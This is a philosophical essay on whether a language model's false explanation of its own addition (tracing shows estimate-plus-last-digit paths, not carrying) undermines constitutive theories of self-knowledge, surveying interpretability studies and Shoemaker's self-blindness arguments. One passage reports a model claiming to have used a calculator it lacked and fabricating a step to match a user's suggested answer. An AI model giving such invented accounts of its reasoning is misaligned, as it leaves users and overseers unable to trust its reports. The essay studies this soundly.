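# Language models' false explanations of their own arithmetic and constitutive theories of self-knowledge

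## The question and the ideas it needs

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic asked one of the company's language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to add 36 and 59. It correctly answered 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. But when they traced the computation inside the network, they found a different procedure. The network made a rough estimate of the sum while working out the exact last digit, then combined the two.

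The case bears on self-knowledge, which in philosophy means a person's knowledge of her own mental states, such as what she feels, thinks, believes or wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), most philosophers since Descartes have thought that this knowledge differs markedly from knowledge of the outside world. They usually say that it seems more secure, and that each person seems able to learn her own mental states in a way that nobody else can. Constitutive theories of self-knowledge explain these differences by denying that a mental state and the subject's belief about it are separate things that some further process must connect. They hold the constitutive thesis, which is that in a rational subject, having an attitude such as a belief and believing that one has it are not wholly distinct facts.

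A model that adds correctly but misdescribes how it adds seems to count against the thesis. Defenders can reply that the thesis only says a rational subject knows what she believes, wants and intends, not that she knows the processes that produce her beliefs. This reply may be right, or it may just be a way to avoid a difficult case. To tell which, we need a few ideas from neural network research and the philosophy of mind.

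### Inside a language model

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It uses a neural network, a large mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers, over enormous amounts of text, until the network predicts well what comes next. Further training shapes the model into an assistant that answers questions. Nobody writes the rules of arithmetic into it. The model develops its own strategies during training, as Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains for a general audience, and its developers cannot read those strategies directly from the numbers.

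Text goes in and comes out as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or special characters. The model produces one token at a time, and each new token takes one pass through the network. At the start of a pass the network turns every token of the text so far into a long list of numbers. The lists then go through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer has two parts. The attention part moves information from one token's position to another's, so that the list at the position of "59" can take up something about "36". The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the lists; each adds its own result to what is already there. If h stands for the lists as they enter a layer, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals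 of networks, give the layer's work (leaving out a rescaling step) as two additions:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The next layer receives h″ and repeats these steps with its own learned numbers. After the last layer, the network converts the list at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and starts another pass.

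Claude 3.5 Haiku had to produce "95" immediately, without writing out any steps. It then generated the sentence about carrying the 1, using one pass through the network for each token, with the answer already in the text it was continuing. Attention can carry over some of what the network computed at earlier positions, so the design does not rule out a report that draws on the addition itself. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given report does so.

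The numbers inside a pass are hard to interpret. Researchers often find that a single neuron, one unit of the network, responds to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader. They therefore look for features, which are interpretable patterns of activity that may be spread over many neurons. One feature might represent "the sum ends in 5". Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activity predict the presence of the concept and that it have a causal effect, so that raising or suppressing the pattern changes what the model does. A pattern can meet both requirements without being the only way the network encodes that concept.

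A circuit is a set of features and the causal links between them that produce an output. Lindsey and colleagues introduce the idea with the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". They found that features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to push the model towards "Austin". The model also uses a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. To check the route through Texas, they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California instead, and the model's answer changed to "Sacramento".

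The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes how the researchers derive such diagrams from a replacement model, in which a more interpretable component approximates the original network's MLPs. A circuit traced in the replacement is a hypothesis about the original, which the researchers test with interventions like the one with California. Lindsey and colleagues report that their tracing gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successes capture a small fraction of what goes on in the model.

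### Attitudes and the knowledge of them

In philosophy, an attitude is a state such as a belief, a desire or an intention, whose content can be stated in a that-clause or an infinitive, as in the belief *that it is hot outside* or the intention *to eat lunch soon*. Different attitudes can have the same content. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) points out that a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has the war as its goal. He also distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from standing ones, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. He suggests looking for a neural network's active attitudes in its activations as it runs, and for its standing attitudes in its weights, the numbers set by training.

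A process is the sequence of causes that produces an attitude or an answer, whether or not the subject could give it as a reason. For example, a woman's belief that the restaurant on the corner is good is an attitude. She may have formed it because a friend praised the food, or because she once walked past in a good mood. Both are processes, but she would offer only the first in defence of her belief. Chalmers draws a similar line between research on the algorithms an AI system executes, which includes the study of circuits, and research on what the system believes and aims at. Lindsey and colleagues' account of the addition is research of the first kind.

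According to inner-sense theories, people know their own attitudes through something like perception. A monitoring mechanism takes a person's mental states as input and produces beliefs about those states as output. For example, when someone looks out of the window and comes to believe that it is snowing, the mechanism registers this belief and causes a second one, that she believes it is snowing. Since the link between the two beliefs is causal, it could break. She would then still believe that it was snowing, and might put on her boots, but would have no idea that she believed it. According to constitutive theories, an attitude and the belief that one has it are not so separate. If someone decides to eat lunch at noon, she does not have to detect her intention afterwards. As long as she is rational and has the concept of an intention, believing that she intends to eat at noon is part of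 having the intention. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, who argued that a rational person could not be blind to her own mind, held that for a rational creature, believing something is in part believing that one believes it.

### Confabulation

*Confabulation*, a post on a philosophy blog, describes a recruiter who recommends Tim for a job over Arya. When the panel asks why, the recruiter answers that Tim is more confident and has more relevant experience. In fact, Arya is just as confident and experienced. Without realizing it, the recruiter chose Tim because of negative associations with Arya's ethnicity and appearance. The recruiter sincerely believes that the choice was based on the stated reasons, which are ones that usually do justify preferring a candidate.

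A confabulation is a sincere but ill-grounded explanation of oneself. It is often false, though it may be true by luck. A liar, by contrast, believes that what they say is false and intends to mislead. Confabulating also differs from admitting ignorance. The recruiter could have accurately said "I don't know why I preferred him", but people who confabulate can seldom give this answer. Bortolotti (2018) observes in *Stranger than fiction* that they are typically not in a position to acknowledge their ignorance, because they are unaware of the information that would correct their explanation.

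Anthropic also uses the word "confabulate" when Claude gives a plausible but untrue answer. The word has to imply less about a model than about a person. It implies sincerity only in the sense that there is no evidence of deceit, and it leaves open whether anything in a model could be sincere. Claude 3.5 Haiku can admit ignorance. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure by that name. Its reply about 36 and 59 contains no such reservation. Lindsey and colleagues write that the model lacks "metacognitive" insight into its ability to add, meaning insight into its own thinking.

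### The challenge as an argument

A critic of constitutive theories can put the case as follows.

1. If the constitutive thesis is true, a rational subject cannot be systematically wrong about her own states of a certain class.
2. The model is systematically wrong about how it computed the sum.
3. How it computed the sum falls in that class.
4. The model is a subject of the kind that the thesis is about.

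Therefore the constitutive thesis is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises because the last three together describe exactly what the first rules out. So a defender has to reject one of the premises.

The first premise is weaker than two claims philosophers have discussed. One is that people are infallible about their mental states, so that nobody can wrongly take herself to be in one. The other is that people are omniscient about them, so that being in a state is enough for knowing that one is in it. Few if any philosophers now hold either claim for all mental states, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that shows why. Kate's therapist mistakenly tells her that she distrusts her mother, and she believes him. She therefore ascribes to herself a distrust she does not have and misses a trust that she does have. Premise 1 is compatible with Kate's case because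 it concerns standing patterns of error rather than occasional mistakes.

It also does not specify which mental states it covers, and theories differ on this. Shoemaker applies his thesis to sensations such as pain as well as to beliefs. Agentialists, who trace self-knowledge to a thinker's responsibility for her own mind, mostly limit their claims to attitudes that express her commitments, such as beliefs and intentions.

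Someone who denies premise 2 can challenge the word "systematically", since a single transcript about a single sum records one error and doesn't establish a pattern. For evidence of a pattern, the critic can cite *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), a paper about the step-by-step reasoning that models write out. It argues that written reasoning runs in a single line while the network computes along many paths at once, and that this mismatch is likely to persist across model sizes and training methods because it comes from the design of transformers. But the evidence on whether models have access to their own internals is mixed. Barez and colleagues conclude that such access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, though it is neither universal nor reliable. A defender might also deny that the model's reply was about its computation. "I carried the 1" could be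 a way of showing how one gets to 95, in which case the model made no error about its own states.

Premise 4 fails if the model has no attitudes, or if it has some but is still not a rational subject. Chalmers says it is highly controversial whether AI systems have minds, and therefore whether they have beliefs. He avoids the dispute by using a generalised sense of attitudes, so broad that a thermostat plausibly has the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees. A constitutive theorist can accept that a model has goals in this sense but insist that a rational subject needs more. What is missing might be participation in a practice of giving and asking for reasons. Experiments on introspection in models do not establish that models take part in such a practice, according to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), a paper on language models and language games.

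A defender who adopts the attitude restriction denies premise 3. On this view, the thesis covers only attitudes, and how the model computed the sum is a process. If the model believes anything in this case, it believes that 36 plus 59 is 95, and its false story about carrying the 1 doesn't affect its knowledge of that belief. The defender can accept the other premises, because even if the model is a rational subject and explains its own arithmetic wrongly every time, that doesn't count against a thesis about attitudes alone.

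## How a model adds 36 and 59, and how it says it did

According to premise 2 of the critic's argument, the model is systematically wrong about how it computed the sum. To check this, we need an account of the computation and a record of the model's own explanation. Lindsey and colleagues provide both, but only for one sum.

### From 36 and 59 to 95

The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and traced the features that led it to produce "95". The important features are active at the equals sign, where the model has to give its answer. Some respond to a number's exact last digit, such as one that is active when the second number ends in 9. Others respond to a number's rough size, such as one for adding something near 57. The computation then follows two main paths in parallel.

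On the low-precision path, the feature for adding something near 57 feeds a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for a sum near 92. These labels are the researchers' approximate names, and each covers a range of nearby numbers, so they don't add up exactly (36 plus 60 is 96). This leaves open whether a state like "the sum is near 92" could be a belief.

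The high-precision path uses only the last digits. When one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, the features for those endings activate what the researchers call a lookup table feature. It works like an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums and activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

The model then combines the paths to choose the next token. The feature for a sum near 92 makes all the numbers in that region more likely, and the feature for sums ending in 5 does the same for 85, 95, 105 and so on. Only 95 gets strong support from both. This simplified account leaves out two other things the researchers found: a path of medium precision and, close to the output, a feature for sums whose last two digits are 95.

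To find out what each feature responds to, the researchers ran 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b each taking every value from 0 to 99, and recorded how active the feature was at the equals sign. An operand plot shows the results as a square grid with a along one side and b along the other. A feature for "b ends in 9" produces ten parallel stripes. A feature for "the sum is near 92" produces a diagonal band, because pairs with the same sum lie on a diagonal. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 produces a lattice of 200 points, 100 where a ends in 6 and b in 9, and 100 where the digits are swapped.

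The grid contains every problem of this kind, so the label doesn't depend on which examples the researchers chose. When they had looked only at examples from ordinary text, they mistook the lookup feature for a general "sum ends in 5" feature, which would also be active for 7 + 8 or 2 + 3.

There is a mathematical reason why the network needs lookup features at all. Suppose that each number makes its own contribution to a feature, u(a) from the first and v(b) from the second, and that the feature is active when u(a) + v(b) exceeds some threshold t. If it is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, then

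u(1) + v(4) > t and u(2) + v(3) > t.

Adding the two and regrouping gives

[u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)] > 2t,

so at least one of the brackets must exceed t. The feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or for 2 + 4, and neither sum is 5. No feature can therefore detect "ends in 5" directly from the two numbers. The network first needs features for particular pairs of digits, and those can feed a general one.

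### Why an estimate and a last digit are enough

Numbers that end in 5 lie ten apart. The estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95, 7 away from 85 and 13 away from 105, so 95 is the closest candidate. More generally, let s be the true sum, e the estimate and d the last digit of s. If

|e − s| < 5,

then s is the only whole number ending in d that lies within 5 of e. Any other number with the same last digit is at least 10 away from s, and so more than 5 away from e.

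For 36 + 59, the answer is the number ending in 5 that is closest to the estimate. Any estimate between 90 and 100 gives 95, which is correct. An estimate of exactly 90 is equally close to 85 and 95, and an estimate of 89 gives 85, which is wrong by ten.

In the schoolbook algorithm, the carried 1 makes the answer 95 rather than 85, since 3 and 5 alone give only 8 tens. In the model, the rough estimate makes that difference because it uses the size of each whole number, including the ones digit. An estimate from the tens digits alone would put the sum between 80 and 98, which allows both 85 and 95. Rounding each number to the nearest ten wouldn't work either, because 40 plus 60 is 100, exactly halfway between 95 and 105. But as long as the network has both sizes to within a few units, it doesn't need a step that moves a 1 from one column to the next.

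"Pick the closest number" is a simplification, because the network adds up support from many features. The researchers tested the structure by pushing groups of features to the negative of their normal values. Doing this to either number's last-digit features also weakened the rest of the last-digit path, but left the features for the size of the sum mostly intact. Suppressing the size features did not affect the last-digit path. So the two paths are largely independent.

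The effects on the answer were less regular. With the 6 suppressed, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the ones column. With the 9 suppressed, it answered 91, although 6 + 6 would give an answer ending in 2. The answer 98 also shows that the label "near 92" is only approximate. The closest number to 92 that ends in 8 is 88, so other features for size probably raised the answer.

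The lookup feature was also active in texts that contain no explicit addition problem. One is a list of references that cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature for 6 and 9 is active. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the lookup feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature helps to produce last digits rather than merely accompanying them, though the experiment used the reference list, not the prompt about 36 and 59.

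### The model's explanation

The model gave its schoolbook explanation in a separate conversation, after the researchers had asked for the sum in one word. It described adding the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carrying the 1, and adding the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

Lindsey and colleagues also traced the "95" in the conversation, in case the model had used a different procedure there from the one it used after "calc:". They found the same set of features for the inputs, the lookup and the sum, so the explanation doesn't match the computation that came just before it. But they traced the answer, not the words of the explanation, so the check doesn't show what made the model write "carried the 1".

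The explanation is partly right. The model did combine the 6 and the 9 from something like memory, as many people do. The explanation is slightly off even here, because it gives the full 15, while the lookup feature leads only to "ends in 5". As far as the tracing shows, the explanation is wrong about the carry, since none of the paths took a 1 from the 15 and added it to 3 and 5. The network used the rough sizes of the whole numbers instead of adding the tens digits.

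The model's explanation is also wrong about the order. Column addition requires adding the ones before the tens, but the network worked on both at once. A sum such as 32 + 45 would separate this error from the one about carrying, because it has no carry. A schoolbook explanation of that sum would be wrong only about the steps and their order.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating human explanations in its training text, and people usually learn to add in columns. It learned to add through backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how to adjust the model during training. Training could produce any internal method that gave correct sums, whether or not it resembled those explanations.

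If this account is correct, the model would give much the same explanation whatever happened inside it. A model that did carry the 1 would still be repeating what people write, and its explanation would be true by luck. Researchers could test this by altering the circuit and checking whether the explanation changes. Lindsey and colleagues report no such test, so their account remains a plausible hypothesis that fits the one dialogue. It also describes how this model learned to explain its arithmetic, and developers could instead train a model on accurate descriptions of its own computations.

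### Other accounts of addition

Several groups have studied addition in models whose weights are public, and they describe it differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked at three models with six to eight billion adjustable numbers each: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They found that the models represent a number a by its size together with its position on several circles:

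a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

On the circle with T = 10, a number's position depends only on its last digit, and on the circle with T = 2, it depends only on whether the number is odd or even. A line and a circle together make a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the representation a generalised helix. A model adds two numbers by combining their rotations, as if turning the hand of a clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the "Clock" algorithm.

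For 36 + 59, each unit is 36 degrees on the circle with T = 10. The last digits, 6 and 9, correspond to turns of 216 and 324 degrees, which add up to 540. Subtracting a full turn of 360 degrees leaves 180, the position of 5, and drops the ten that the schoolbook algorithm would carry. On the circle with T = 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, and the turns for 36 and 59 add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95.

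To test whether the models use these positions, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a model's internal representation of a number with their fitted helix. This restored the right answer almost as well as inserting the original activations. But they could not isolate the step that turns the two helices into the helix of the sum. The helix also mattered less in Llama than in the other two models, and they say the Clock may be one of several methods working together.

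In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced much of that step in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in a single layer, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. The neurons form groups, and each group computes the sum on its own circle, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Switching off the 28 neurons cut the model's accuracy at addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's other MLP neurons cut it only to 86%. The model uses the same neurons for dates. When asked which month comes six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. However, the researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their normal size to steer the model's answers through them, and they do not assume that other models have the same mechanism.

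The circle of 100 has a separate place for every number from 0 to 99. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, where several members of the team work, suggests why other circles are still useful. Positions on a large circle are imprecise, and 17 lies very close to 16 and 18. The circle of 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and so separates 17 from both neighbours. When Feucht and colleagues switched off two neurons for odd and even in the task with months, probability moved to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. Claude 3.5 Haiku does something similar when it uses a rough size to narrow the range and an exact remainder to pick out one number in it.

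*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) instead describes a "bag of heuristics", in which no single procedure produces the answer. Many neurons each apply a simple rule, such as favouring results in a certain range or with a certain pattern of digits. The researchers who studied Claude 3.5 Haiku found many of the same rules, but also found that the rules build on one another, with lookup features feeding into features for the sum. Other features don't fit the Clock account well. For example, a small set of circles cannot describe the features that respond to sums beginning with particular digits, such as 9.

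These disagreements are partly about how to describe the same kind of activity. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that phrases like "the addition circuit" hide several interacting computations, each ambiguous on its own. "Near 92" and "ends in 5" fit that description well. On any of these accounts, the model's explanation leaves out the parallel computations.

### Do language models carry?

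The model's explanation would be more credible if language models turned out to represent carries. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small transformer trained on multiplication learns to build an explicit carry when spaces between the digits give it a place to store one. But for large models trained on general text, the paper cites several studies whose findings do not fit an algorithm that carries from right to left.

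Other evidence is harder to interpret. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), researchers took activations from 347 + 415, where the ones digits produce a carry, and inserted them into the part of the network that handles the ones digit of 347 + 231. They concluded that the network processes each digit position largely independently and that a separate mechanism probably handles carries. If so, some carrying may happen outside the parts they traced.

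*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of interpreting neural networks, shows that whether a model appears to use a carry can depend on which test problems are used. A "carry the one" variable appeared in the middle layers of a Llama model when the problems were designed to add or remove a carry, but the result did not hold up when the problems were chosen at random.

Dalton (2026) reports a similar result for Olmo-3-7B in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*. Probes, small classifiers trained to read a quantity from a network's activations, could recover the carries. But changing the supposed carry inside the network rarely changed the answer to the predicted one. In the fully trained model, one method produced the predicted answer in 12.5% of 64 test pairs, and another never did. A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use a carry,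 because the digits being added, such as 6 and 9, already determine whether there is one.

Errors are just as ambiguous. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) interprets a digit that is one too low as a lost carry. But a model that works like Claude 3.5 Haiku could make the same error without carrying at all. If its estimate for 36 + 59 were 89, it would answer 85, as would a pupil who forgot to carry the 1.

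Longer sums raise a problem that 36 + 59 does not, because a model that writes its answer in several pieces starts from the left and has to choose the leading digits before it has written the later ones. Some researchers have proposed that models do this by looking one digit ahead. To choose the hundreds digit, for example, a model would check whether the tens digits alone add to 10 or more. This fails when they add to exactly 9, because the carry then depends on the ones digits. If the proposal is right, models anticipate carries in longer sums, but still not in the order of the schoolbook algorithm.

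### One dialogue and the word "systematically"

The tracing method is better at showing that a mechanism is present than that it is absent, which limits the evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku did not carry. Its diagrams, called attribution graphs, take the network's attention patterns as given and don't explain how they arose. They contain "error nodes", which stand for activity that the replacement model fails to reproduce and that nobody can interpret. They normally leave out inactive features, even where a feature's suppression helps to explain the output. The researchers then remove the less influential parts and group the rest by hand. The method could miss a weak carrying path at any of these stages. Such a path is plausible, since Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms working in parallel for almost every prompt.

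The swaps and suppressions are weaker evidence against column addition than they seem. Replacing 6 and 9 with 9 and 9 changes the sum of the ones digits from 15 to 18. Both sums produce a carry, so column addition would also turn 95 into 98, and 1995 into 1998. A better test would insert a pair that produces no carry, such as 1 and 2. Column addition would then give 83, because the tens would lose the carried 1, while a model that estimated the size of the sum independently would give 93.

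The best evidence against a carry is that the features for the size of the sum stayed mostly intact when the researchers suppressed those for the last digits. If the tens had depended on a carry from the ones, the size features should have changed. The model's explanation was therefore probably wrong about the main route to the answer, even if the model also did some carrying. Dalton calls Lindsey and colleagues' evidence for schoolbook-style algorithms in language models suggestive but not definitive, and the evidence against such an algorithm here deserves similar caution.

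There is much less evidence about the explanation than about the circuit. The operand plots cover 10,000 sums, but the published dialogue contains only one question and reply, about one of those sums. The critic can say that the model's error has a lasting cause. If the model learned to explain addition by imitating people, it should describe column addition for most of the other sums too, and be wrong each time. That prediction is reasonable, but nobody has confirmed the hypothesis behind it by asking the model about those sums.

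The same model's accounts of its own work are not always false. Lindsey and colleagues gave it problems to solve with written reasoning. When it needed the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it was using the square root of 64, and the tracing showed that it was. But when it had to find the cosine of 23423, which it can't calculate directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had none, and the tracing showed no sign of a real calculation. In another version of this problem, the user suggested an answer, and the model worked backwards from it to invent an intermediate step. In all these cases, unlike in the dialogue about 36 and 59, the model wrote its reasoning before its final answer, so the reasoning could affect that answer.

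Dalton studied addition problems in which Olmo-3-7B wrote out its working before answering, and blocked the model's access to particular statements in that working. After the last stage of training, blocking statements about carries disrupted what followed more than blocking comparable random statements did. A model's later claim that it carried may therefore be true if it wrote "carry the 1" on the way to its answer, but Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote nothing before "95".

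None of these studies repeats the original comparison. Kantamneni and Tegmark, and Feucht and colleagues, traced addition without asking the models how they did it, and Dalton studied working that came before the answer. Repeating the comparison on other models has become easier since Anthropic publicly released its tracing tools. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by outside researchers at Goodfire, has already applied the method to a mechanism that was understood beforehand. The missing study would trace a model's computation on many sums, with and without carries, and ask the model each time how it got the answer, varying the wording. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024, and newer models may do better or worse.

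A defender can reject premise 2 on the grounds that one dialogue isn't a pattern, but only until someone runs that experiment, which is possible with existing tools.

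## What constitutive theories promise, and on what grounds

Constitutive theories of self-knowledge differ on which states a rational subject cannot be systematically wrong about. Asking Claude 3.5 Haiku about more sums could therefore show whether it is systematically wrong about its own arithmetic, but not whether such an error matters to these theories.

### The thesis in both directions

A constitutive theorist can claim that a rational subject who believes something also believes that she believes it, or that a rational subject who takes herself to believe something really does believe it, or both. Let Bp mean that the subject believes that p, BBp that she believes that she believes it, and C that she meets certain conditions, such as being rational and having the concept of belief. The claims are then:

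(T) Necessarily, if C and Bp, then BBp.

(A) Necessarily, if C and BBp, then Bp.

T stands for "transparency" and A for "authority", following Bilgrami's *Précis of Self-Knowledge and Resentment* (2010). If T is true, someone who meets the conditions cannot believe that the shop is shut without also believing that she believes it. If A is true, she cannot be wrong when she thinks she believes that the shop is shut.

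T and A do not by themselves make a theory constitutive. Parrott (2017) points out in *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge* that both could be true of two separate states that always occurred together. Constitutive theorists add that being in one of the states is part of what it is to be in the other. Similarly, nothing can be scarlet without being red, and no mechanism has to ensure this, because being red is part of what it is to be scarlet. Parrott calls the view that constitutive theorists reject the Distinct Existence Thesis.

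Shoemaker starts from the attitude and defends T, on which a rational person's belief is enough to give her the second-order belief that she has it. He also defends A. MIT's *Rationalism* (2015), a set of seminar notes, summarises a 2009 paper in which he held that the second-order belief contains the first-order one as a part and so cannot outlast it. If someone seems to be wrong in thinking that she believes something, Shoemaker holds that she does believe it but also believes the opposite.

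According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Annalisa Coliva holds that taking oneself to believe something can constitute believing it. Jane Heal claims, more cautiously, that the second-order belief (the belief that one believes something) is one necessary part of a set of conditions that together suffice for the first-order belief. Matthew Boyle holds that believing something and believing that one believes it are a single state, which people can conceive of in two ways.

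The conditions in C rule out some apparent counterexamples. Shoemaker, as quoted in Cox (2020), *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief*, requires "a certain degree of rationality, intelligence, and conceptual capacity". A small child or an animal may believe that it is about to rain without being able to think about beliefs, so neither is a counterexample. Cox would add that the person must take some interest in whether she has the belief, since people don't usually form views about attitudes that don't interest them. He also sets aside beliefs about oneself that rest on inference. Kate's belief that she distrusts her mother, which she got from her therapist, is arguably one of these.

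Such conditions protect the thesis but can make it hard to test. If a defender explains every failure of self-knowledge by saying that the person wasn't being rational, without other evidence of this, no failure could count against the thesis. Parrott also doubts whether a connection that holds only under further conditions is necessary.

### The argument from self-blindness

The best-known argument for a constitutive theory is the one that Shoemaker directed against inner-sense theories. In Parrott's reconstruction it runs as follows.

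1. If a person's mental states and her beliefs about them are wholly distinct, then self-blindness is possible.
2. Self-blindness is not possible.

Therefore a person's mental states and her beliefs about them are not wholly distinct.

On Shoemaker's premises, a self-blind person has the concepts of belief, desire and so on, and is as intelligent and rational as anyone else, but she can find out what she believes or wants only as other people could. She might watch her own behaviour or learn about herself "by discovering facts about her own neurophysiological states" (Shoemaker, quoted in Byrne and Paul 2015, *Shoemaker on self-blindness*). The definition therefore treats studying one's own brain as a third-person way of learning about one's mind, so a person can be ignorant of her brain without being self-blind.

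The blindness has to be complete. A wounded soldier who doesn't notice his pain until the battle is over still has the capacity to notice pains.

Shoemaker uses a comparison with the senses to support the claim that distinctness would make self-blindness possible. Trees and mountains could exist in a world where no creature could see them, and blind people are no less rational for lacking sight. If people learned of their beliefs through an inner sense, a person could lack that sense and still have her beliefs and her reason.

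To show that self-blindness is impossible, Shoemaker imagines a rational man, George, who is self-blind about his beliefs, and looks for anything in George's behaviour that would reveal this. He considers Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining". The sentence can be true, since it can rain without the speaker believing it. But it is absurd to assert, because someone who asserts the first half presents herself as believing what she then says she doesn't believe. George is rational and knows what "believe" means, so he will recognise that the sentence is improper and avoid it, even when his evidence about the weather supports the first half and his evidence about himself supports the second.

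George will also see that he should answer yes to "Do you believe that it is raining?" exactly when he would answer yes to "Is it raining?" He can use "I believe" to make a guarded claim, as people do when they say "I believe the keys are in my office" on a hunch. He will sometimes even volunteer reports of his beliefs. When he plans on the assumption that it is raining, he knows that he is acting like someone who believes it, and telling a companion "I believe it's raining" may help them coordinate. Nothing he does, then, distinguishes him from anyone else. If he were still self-blind, everyone else might be too, for all anyone could tell. Shoemaker concludes that it is absurd to suppose that George is self-blind.

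Byrne and Paul think that George would sometimes give himself away. Suppose he knows that the cat has come in soaking wet and that the forecast is for rain. He also notices that he is going out without an umbrella, carrying important papers that rain would spoil. What he knows about the weather is evidence that it is raining, while his behaviour is evidence that he doesn't believe it is. He won't assert the paradoxical sentence, but unlike an ordinary person, he will be puzzled.

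Shoemaker considered this case and replied that George has left out some of the evidence about himself, namely that he has evidence of rain. If a neighbour knew about the cat and the forecast and still went out without an umbrella, we would guess that she couldn't find it, not that she expected to stay dry. But having the evidence about the cat involves believing that the cat came in wet. To count it as evidence about himself, George must already know that he believes this. The argument can't assume that he has this kind of knowledge, so the reply seems circular.

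A George who behaved flawlessly might also be faking. Shoemaker is not a behaviourist, so he cannot treat the right behaviour as self-knowledge. Parrott defends him by suggesting that the story is meant to show that George's rationality alone takes him from what he thinks is true to the right statements about his beliefs, whether or not anyone is watching. Byrne and Paul reply that even so, George may only have shown that rational people have a backup for their inner sense. People with red-green colour blindness use other cues to apply the words "red" and "green" so well that nobody discovered the condition until 1798, yet nobody infers from this that ordinary colour vision doesn't exist.

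Kind (2003) argues in *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox* that Shoemaker confuses introspective awareness with self-knowledge. Introspective awareness is only one way of getting self-knowledge. George may know what he believes from third-person evidence, and so avoid Moore's paradox without any introspective awareness. He would then be self-blind in Shoemaker's own sense. Even if rational creatures can always know their own minds, they might do so through an inner sense.

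Shoemaker had anticipated part of this in his 1994 lectures. He denied that ordinary people regularly reason as George does. According to Notre Dame's *A guide to Shoemaker’s ‘Self-knowledge and inner sense’* (2004), he claimed that first-order beliefs, together with normal intelligence, rationality and concepts, are enough to explain the behaviour that leads us to credit people with beliefs about their beliefs. On one reading in the guide, an inner sense would then be redundant, and it would be strange for evolution to have supplied one. This argument from economy gives a fair reason to doubt that people have an inner sense, but no reason to think that nobody could have one and lose it.

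### Revising a belief

Another of Shoemaker's arguments doesn't depend on what George would say. Rational people revise their beliefs in response to new experience, making those beliefs more consistent and coherent. According to Shoemaker, to remove an inconsistency rationally, a person must know their own attitudes. If so, no rational person could be self-blind.

Suppose Ana believes that the library closes at eight on Fridays and that today is Friday. At half past eight she walks past and sees that it is open. She now has three claims in front of her:

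- The library closes at eight on Fridays.
- Today is Friday.
- The library is open at half past eight today.

Any two of these rule out the third, so at least one must be false, but logic alone doesn't settle which. Ana clearly remembers the opening hours from a sign on the door, but she is on holiday and has lost track of the days. So she looks at her phone, sees that it is Thursday, and gives up the belief that it is Friday. On Shoemaker's account, Ana has to know what she believes to see which arguments bear on it. An argument that today is Thursday gives someone reason to change their mind only if they believe it is some other day.

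The MIT notes raise the objection that revision might be automatic and subpersonal, happening in Ana's cognitive system without being something she herself does. The sight of the open door might weaken her belief about the day much as a drop in temperature switches on a heater. The notes reply that even if some revision is automatic, Ana also does something to resolve the conflict, and only a belief about her beliefs could make it reasonable for her to look at her phone.

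This seems too strong. Ana could look at her phone because she thinks it may not be Friday. That thought is about the calendar, and it makes it reasonable to look even if she never thinks about her own beliefs.

The argument works better for what the philosopher Tyler Burge calls critical reasoning, in which a person reviews her beliefs as beliefs and asks whether she is right to hold them. Burge observes that the result of such a review has to bear on the belief directly. If Ana decides that she has no good reason to think it is Friday, she has an immediate reason to stop thinking so. If she knew of the belief only from her behaviour, she would be judging it as she would someone else's belief, which might well persist whatever she concluded. Critical reasoning therefore seems to require first-person knowledge of what one believes, but the argument leaves open whether it also requires knowledge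 of why one believes it.

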